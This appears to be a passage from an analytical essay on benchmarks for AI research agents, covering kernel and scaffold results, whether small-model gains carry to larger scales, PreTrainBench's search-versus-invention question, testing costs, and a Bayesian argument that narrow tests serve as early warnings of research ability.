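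A kernel's value also depends on the program that uses it. *rl-triton* (2026) describes faster kernels for a step in reinforcement learning that assigns credit for rewards to actions. With a small network, that step took 10% to 15% of the time for each update in a common implementation, and the new kernels made the whole update 1.11 to 1.16 times as fast. With a larger network, the step took about 2.2% of the time, and the update was only about 1.02 times as fast. Organizers who want to reward useful kernels should time complete programs, or at least report how much of the running time each operation takes.

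Srikanth and colleagues also found that some narrow skills transfer well. The final scaffold beat the starting version on all four outside benchmarks, none of which had influenced the rewriting. One involved improving a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. The final scaffold raised forecast skill by an average of 0.79 over three runs, compared with 0.26 for the starting version and 0.40 for the human-built scaffold. So a scaffold that is good at raising one score may also be good at raising very different ones. But each of these benchmarks supplied a score to improve, so the results provide little evidence about the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

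### From small models to large ones

The optimizer Muon is the best-known example of important research coming from a small contest. It began in the NanoGPT speedrun, on a model with roughly 100 million parameters, and many developers later adopted it. Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Agents have also found improvements that work on larger models, though over a smaller increase in size. For example, the 20 changes from Karpathy's loop sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

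Muon is famous because it still helped in larger models, so its success cannot show what fraction of small-scale improvements carry over. The size of the benefit may also change in larger models. The optimizers that Wen and colleagues compared lost some of their lead over AdamW as model size increased. A designer who saw only the small-model results would have greatly overestimated the savings at the larger size.

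A simple model shows how an advantage can disappear. Suppose that with training compute $C$, the old method reaches a loss of $E + AC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one reaches $E + BC^{-\beta}$, where $E$ is the lowest loss that either can approach. The old method then needs $k$ times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, where

$$k = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}.$$

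If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If $\beta$ is 5% smaller than $\alpha$, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies $k$ by $1000^{-0.05} \approx 0.71$, so a method that was 1.4 times as efficient in the small test would lose its advantage. A test at one size can't distinguish these cases.

Testing a method at several sizes can show how its performance changes with compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports the company's results at four training budgets, from $10^{21}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOPs, and fits a curve through them. On private code, its recipe needs about 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro's to reach the same loss. The factor is 45 on research papers and 127 on mathematics problems, so it depends heavily on the test data. It also reflects everything that differs between the two companies'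 models, including training data, so it can't show how much any single method contributed.

Chai used one recipe for four sizes of model. The largest did far better than the smallest, but larger models usually do better with any reasonable recipe. To find out whether a recipe keeps its advantage at every size, researchers have to train a rival recipe at the same sizes.

Benchmark organizers can estimate whether an agent's advantage over the baseline will hold in larger models by also training smaller ones. Repeating the agent's and the baseline's final training runs with a quarter and a sixteenth of the compute adds only 31% to the compute each one uses. If the agent's advantage shrinks steadily from the smallest run to the largest, it will probably shrink further in a larger model.

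### Search or invention

One proposed remedy for the objection that PreTrainBench is only a search for published recipes is to test the agents' methods at a larger scale. This would filter out tricks that work only on small models, but it would not show whether an agent invented its method or copied it, since a copied recipe would pass if it worked well on large models and a new idea would fail if it helped only small ones.

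Testing larger models would also be expensive. Under the 20-token rule, a model with four times as many parameters takes 16 times as much compute to train. For PreTrainBench, that means about 6,100 H100-hours per method, or roughly $18,000 at $3 per hour. Training a model with ten times as many parameters would cost about $115,000. Organizers could afford such tests for a few leading entries at most.

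The organizers could avoid giving credit for search more cheaply by doing the search beforehand. They could take the strongest public recipe they can find, run it for 24 hours on the same 16 H100s, and count only improvements beyond that result. The run would cost about $1,150, plus the engineers' time. An agent could still win by finding a better public recipe that the organizers missed, so someone would have to read the winning code and compare it with earlier work.

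To test invention more strictly, organizers have to keep the answer out of the agent's reach. Epoch AI blocked the internet and chose a paper that the agents had not learned from, but by the time the write-up was finished, newer models had learned from it. Unpublished papers solve this problem for a while, but organizers have to find willing authors and take up days of their time. A test of invention therefore needs new material for each generation of models.

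Allowing agents to search for existing methods is a flaw only if a benchmark is meant to test invention. PreTrainBench is a good measure of how well agents find and adapt published recipes, as long as nobody presents its scores as evidence that agents can come up with new ideas.

### The case for narrow tests

Defenders of these benchmarks point out that improving a fixed score is a real part of AI development. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI lists optimizing kernels and training recipes among the real research tasks in its internal tests, along with debugging, running experiments and improving another model. Agents that do such work well can save researchers time even if they never have an original idea.

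The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to choose training settings, select GPUs and run the post-training script. OpenAI has said that this saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card for the models doesn't mention it. The work was useful, but running a training script is closer to engineering than to inventing a method.

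The company Mirendil went further in October 2026. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade report, describes how one researcher and a group of agents pretrained a language model for code in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of compute. The agents did more than 99% of the programming, experiments and debugging, while the researcher set the direction, checked results and made the key decisions. On seven outside code repositories, the model ranked second to Kimi K3 among the base models compared. Agents with good engineering skills can evidently replace much of a large team if someone supplies the judgment.

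How much narrow skill speeds up AI progress depends on where that progress comes from. Kirgis and colleagues concede that open-ended research may not be on the critical path, and that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on it. If companies can make most of their progress by improving well-defined scores, a restricted benchmark could predict faster development better than a shadow evaluation could. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, agents that excel at these benchmarks will speed up the work between ideas, but the lack of new ideas will then limit progress.

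Narrow tests are also useful as an early warning, because they are cheap enough to repeat with every new model. For this purpose, low scores tell more than high ones. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new agent can do independent AI research. Suppose also that 95% of agents with this ability would score high on the benchmark, as would 60% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, a high score raises the probability only to

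$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.60} \approx 28\%,$$

while a low score reduces it to 3%. These inputs are invented, but the asymmetry will appear whenever engineering skill is necessary for research and not sufficient. A low score is reassuring only if the organizers gave the agent a good scaffold and enough time. And once agents without research ability score high as often as those with it, a high score leaves the estimate at 20%, and the organizers need a harder test.
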